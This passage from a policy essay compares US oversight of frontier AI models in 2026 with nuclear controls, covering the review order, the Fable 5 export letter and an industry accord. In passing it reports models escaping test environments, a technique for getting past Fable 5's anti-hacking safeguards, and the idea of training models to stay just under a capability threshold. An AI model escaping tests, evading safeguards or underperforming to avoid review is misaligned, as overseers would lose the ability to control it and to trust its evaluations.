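Horowitz and Kahn see a more fundamental problem than enforcement. Nuclear technology has one use of overwhelming strategic importance and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so the world can tolerate tight controls on it. Because AI has uses across the whole economy, restricting its inputs would burden hospitals and factories as well as weapons laboratories, so governments would face constant pressure to make exceptions.

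AI also comes mainly from private companies. Klyman and Piliero cite a count showing that companies produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. The wartime bomb project could impose secrecy on people who worked for it, and the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissile material. No government has comparable control over the chips, staff and knowledge used to build a frontier model.

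The hardest objection for supporters of chip controls to answer is that a slightly older AI model is only slightly less useful than the newest one. Nuclear weapons are different in Horowitz and Kahn's view, because a country either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. If freely available AI models are good enough for most business, criminal and military work, keeping the newest chips from an adversary may not prevent much harm.

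That objection is strong against a plan to stop AI from spreading at all, but weaker against a plan to delay the spread of the few capabilities that only the newest models have, such as the most advanced hacking. Defenders can use even a few months' delay to repair their systems. Horowitz and Kahn also overstate the contrast with nuclear weapons. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants as proof that possession is what counts. But Iran had no bomb, and its enemies attacked because of how close it might be to having one.

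In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, LaRoche and Panda instead challenge the analogy by arguing that nuclear controls have a worse record than their admirers believe. According to Minval Politika's translation of the essay, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes after the United States offered security guarantees and access to its markets and threatened to withdraw military support. Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would have the inspections but not the alliances and threats that often led states to give up weapons programmes.

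LaRoche and Panda also think AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have escaped from test environments, but they consider these incidents too remote from most people's lives to sustain pressure for lasting oversight. The Baruch Plan shows that even a catastrophe would not guarantee an agreement.

The critics recommend other precedents. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would regulate what states do with AI. They suggest adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. In their version, governments would notify one another of large training runs or dangerous incidents.

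### Hatz's reply

Hatz accepts most of the differences that the critics list, but disputes that they make the comparison useless. In the 43 works she reviewed, she finds three uses for the comparison that don't depend on the technologies being alike. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, such as deterrence. It offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, since officials once took international ownership of the nuclear industry seriously. If a nuclear control would fail for AI because software is easy to copy, she counts that as a useful finding.

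Her sample is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because she selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, and someone who thought that pointless would be unlikely to have written one. She also argues for studying nuclear controls rather than copying them, so Horowitz and Kahn could accept her argument and still oppose an IAEA for AI.

The critics' own proposals give her some support. Klyman and Piliero want the United States and China to share AI safety technology. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons that they say the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Another study in Hatz's review, by Ding, finds that sharing becomes harder as the technology grows more complex, because the two sides have to cooperate closely and may expose secrets to each other. Panda considers verification one of the areas in which the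 nuclear experience offers guidance. But LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

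## How does the US review of frontier models begun in 2026 compare with nuclear review?

The American review of frontier models is quicker and less formal than the nuclear reviews, and its criteria are secret. President Trump created it as a voluntary arrangement by executive order on 2 June 2026. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two models that Anthropic had already released, and the company withdrew them worldwide. Since then, developers have had to plan for both the voluntary review and the possibility that the government will use export law against their models.

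### What the June order says

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up the review. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency. They had two tasks:

1. They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model".
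2. They had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those other partners. The public may get the model well after the partners do, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last. A draft that Trump abandoned in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

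The order's threshold concerns cyber capabilities only. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The review is voluntary in a limited sense. Nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but Section 5 preserves the powers Congress has already given agencies, including power over exports. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, or that the review has run too long, cannot sue under the order.

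The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office, warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly or if the review is too short. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

### The unpublished framework

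Officials have said very little about the framework. On 3 August a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Those three had commented on a draft. The official implied that the document was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) also reports confirmation that the framework was finished, but gives no details.

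What outsiders know of its contents comes from unnamed people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives these details:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
- It excludes open models and says that nothing in it restricts them once developers have released them.
- The models stay in high-security storage during the review, with limits on who can use them and detailed logs of who does.
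- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will receive, but it cannot prevent accidents during development.

The strangest part of the leaked framework is that it excludes open models. The case for checking a model before release is stronger for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. According to a source in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have no reason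 to seek. That does not explain why the framework also excludes American developers who publish their weights.

CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it might prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The Fable 5 order

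On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. It came without warning, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

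The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

The government was worried about a way to get past the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards before the letter went out. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny this. S&P Global (2026)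 reported that he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the length of the restrictions as 18 days, measured to the withdrawal. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) gives 19 days, which fits the date Fable 5 returned.

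Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). *Trump administration lifts export controls on Anthropic Claude*, an article on the minor business site American Companies, reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of tested attempts. If so, the order led to a fix. But De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out that customers lost a critical product with no published criteria and no defined way to get it back.

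### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a Commerce rule under which officials can tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing this, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person.

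Both grounds also depend on treating access to a model as an export, even though a customer abroad never sees the weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it.

The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, the copying of a model's capability through its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is unconvincing. An expert can also roughly reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable object code, yet Commerce's rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude object code.

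The nuclear rules would have raised less doubt, because Part 810 expressly covers advice as well as technology. Lutnick was trying to apply a general export law about as broadly, though Congress and his department had written it with goods, software and documents in mind.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the legal theory behind it untested. In the *Progressive* case, the government similarly gave up its injunction before an appeals court could rule.

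### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 in stages. It had shown the government the model's capabilities and, at the government's request, was giving the model first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose identities it had shared with officials. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" until officials had developed a process they could repeat for later models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the partners as vetted.

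De Mooy puts the restricted stage at two weeks. She wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations were approved for early access, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

No known order compelled OpenAI to do this. But the company agreed while Commerce was keeping a rival's best models off the market, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. In July Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

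The closest nuclear parallel is the informal pressure that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) put on private centrifuge and fusion companies. No court decided whether the AEC could have compelled them.

### The four systems compared

| | Frontier-model review | Restricted Data | Reactor licensing | Part 810 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order; export law for the Fable 5 letter | Atomic Energy Act | Atomic Energy Act | Atomic Energy Act and a DOE regulation |
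| Published trigger | No | Yes: a definition in the Act | Yes: building or operating a reactor | Yes: lists of activities and countries |
| Who decides | NSA director on coverage; various officials on the review; commerce secretary on the Fable 5 letter | DOE | NRC | Energy secretary, with the State Department's agreement |
| Time limit | 30 days before partners receive the model; no published limit afterwards | None: secret until released | 18 months for a new reactor | Often many months in practice |
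| Appeal | None in the order | Anyone can request release and appeal a refusal | Hearing before a board, then the commissioners and the courts | No public hearing on an application |
| Secrecy of the criteria | Threshold classified; framework unpublished | Definition public; some detailed guides secret | Public | Public |
| Sanction | None in the order; criminal and civil penalties under export law | Prison, fines, injunctions | Refusal, shutdown, loss of licence | Refusal; prison for acting without permission |

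Even the most secretive nuclear system has public rules for what it covers. A physicist can read in the Atomic Energy Act that weapon design is restricted, although she cannot see every fact that officials consider secret. De Mooy writes that export controls have worked the same way for decades, with the government publishing thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

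She wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before a training run ends whether its model will need one. That prediction is hard because developers do not know in advance exactly what a model will be able to do. Still, the government could publish a category such as "finds unknown software flaws and writes working exploits" without revealing much, since foreign governments already know from the order that the NSA is testing cyber capability.

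On paper, the 30-day limit is by far the shortest in the table, which makes sense for a product that may be obsolete within a year or two. But De Mooy says the GPT-5.6 release showed that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. She would let the developer release the model when the period ends unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated its reasons.

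This would be more generous than reactor licensing. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) misses its 18-month deadline, it may lose fees, but the applicant still cannot build. De Mooy's rule is reasonable for a closed model because its developer can withdraw it. The rule would be much riskier for open-weight models if the government later extended the review to them.

The Fable 5 letter needed only one department's decision. Kessler told Congress that it had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments would normally examine an export licence application, much as several agencies do under Part 810. Those consultations are slow, but they give officials with other interests a chance to object. In such a review, an official might have asked how a company could exclude foreigners without cutting off everyone else.

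The NSA's role also recalls the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the AEC. The agency protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it might want to use the capability it is judging. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

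The obvious civilian candidate, the Commerce Department's testing centre CAISI, is weak. The Associated Press reported in November that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, América TeVé). It had no permanent director. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre, now called CAISSI to include the president's preferred term "super intelligence", has also stopped publishing its reports on models. Critics worry about White House influence at the NRC too, but the NRC still publishes its licensing decisions and the safety evaluations behind them.

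Anthropic's letter gave no reasons for the decision, and De Mooy argues that a developer "cannot meaningfully challenge a determination it does not understand". She would require the government to explain its decisions in writing, with narrow redactions for national security, and let developers appeal to a different authority.

### The case for secret criteria and informal speed

A column in Semafor argues that nobody has a mature safety test for AI, so the government is not concealing one. Air travel became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation, and AI companies still hold most of the knowledge about AI safety. On this view, the review's real purpose is to give the government a head start on new hacking capabilities, for both attack and defence, and a government would want to keep that private anyway.

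There are also practical reasons to classify the tests. A developer who knew the exact tasks could train a model to stay just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed a chip to fall below a published export limit. Attackers could also learn from a published result which American systems a model had penetrated.

The case for speed is stronger. The agencies had 60 days to produce the framework, whereas ordinary rulemaking takes almost nine months by Mark and Scher's figures. The Fable 5 letter took effect immediately. If someone had found an easy way to unlock the model's hacking skills, a long hearing before the letter would have given attackers time to use it. Part 810 reviews can safely be slow because the foreign client normally has to wait for the technology, but Fable 5 was already available to the public.

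These arguments justify secret tests and some emergency power, but they give the government no reason to hide the rules for extending a review, the criteria for choosing partners, or the number of models it has examined. An emergency power can also come with a hearing afterwards. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down immediately when safety requires it, and the licence holder can then contest the order.

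### De facto licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He told Semafor that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than what the Biden administration had done (*White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

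Critics also think secrecy favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that have not seen the framework may not volunteer for a review they do not understand. A newcomer close to the threshold is at the greatest disadvantage, because it has to guess what officials want, while OpenAI or Anthropic can ask them.

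"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June, when Anthropic needed a licence to serve its foreign customers and OpenAI limited its release at the government's request. It is harder to say whether the term still fits, because outsiders cannot tell whether the government has delayed or discouraged any model since August.

In one respect, developers are worse off than reactor licence holders. A reactor licence gives a legal right to operate under stated conditions, and the NRC must follow a formal procedure to revoke it. A developer that completes the 30-day review can advertise that, but the June order doesn't protect it from an export letter the next day. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and says the June action did not meet that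 standard.

### What the draft Act and the accord would change

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which the Congressional Research Service described in July as a discussion draft, would give oversight of frontier models a statutory basis. It includes transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. De Mooy reports that it uses a public threshold of 10^26 training operations, so a company could tell in advance whether the law applied to it.

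Better algorithms would make that threshold outdated, as they would the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill. Further training after the main run can also add dangerous abilities without pushing the total over the threshold. De Mooy would use the threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for important later changes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes in another direction. Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promises to have:

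- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the work.

The accord is broader than the June order in some ways. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, and it also covers models that gain unauthorized access to systems. Its controls apply during training, so they might catch an accident like the Hugging Face attack. But the companies, not the government, arrange the checks, and the accord says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time."

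The administration set dates at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. The companies also plan to write standards together. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

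The accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If one of those companies is sued after an accident, it may have to explain why it had no outside auditor.
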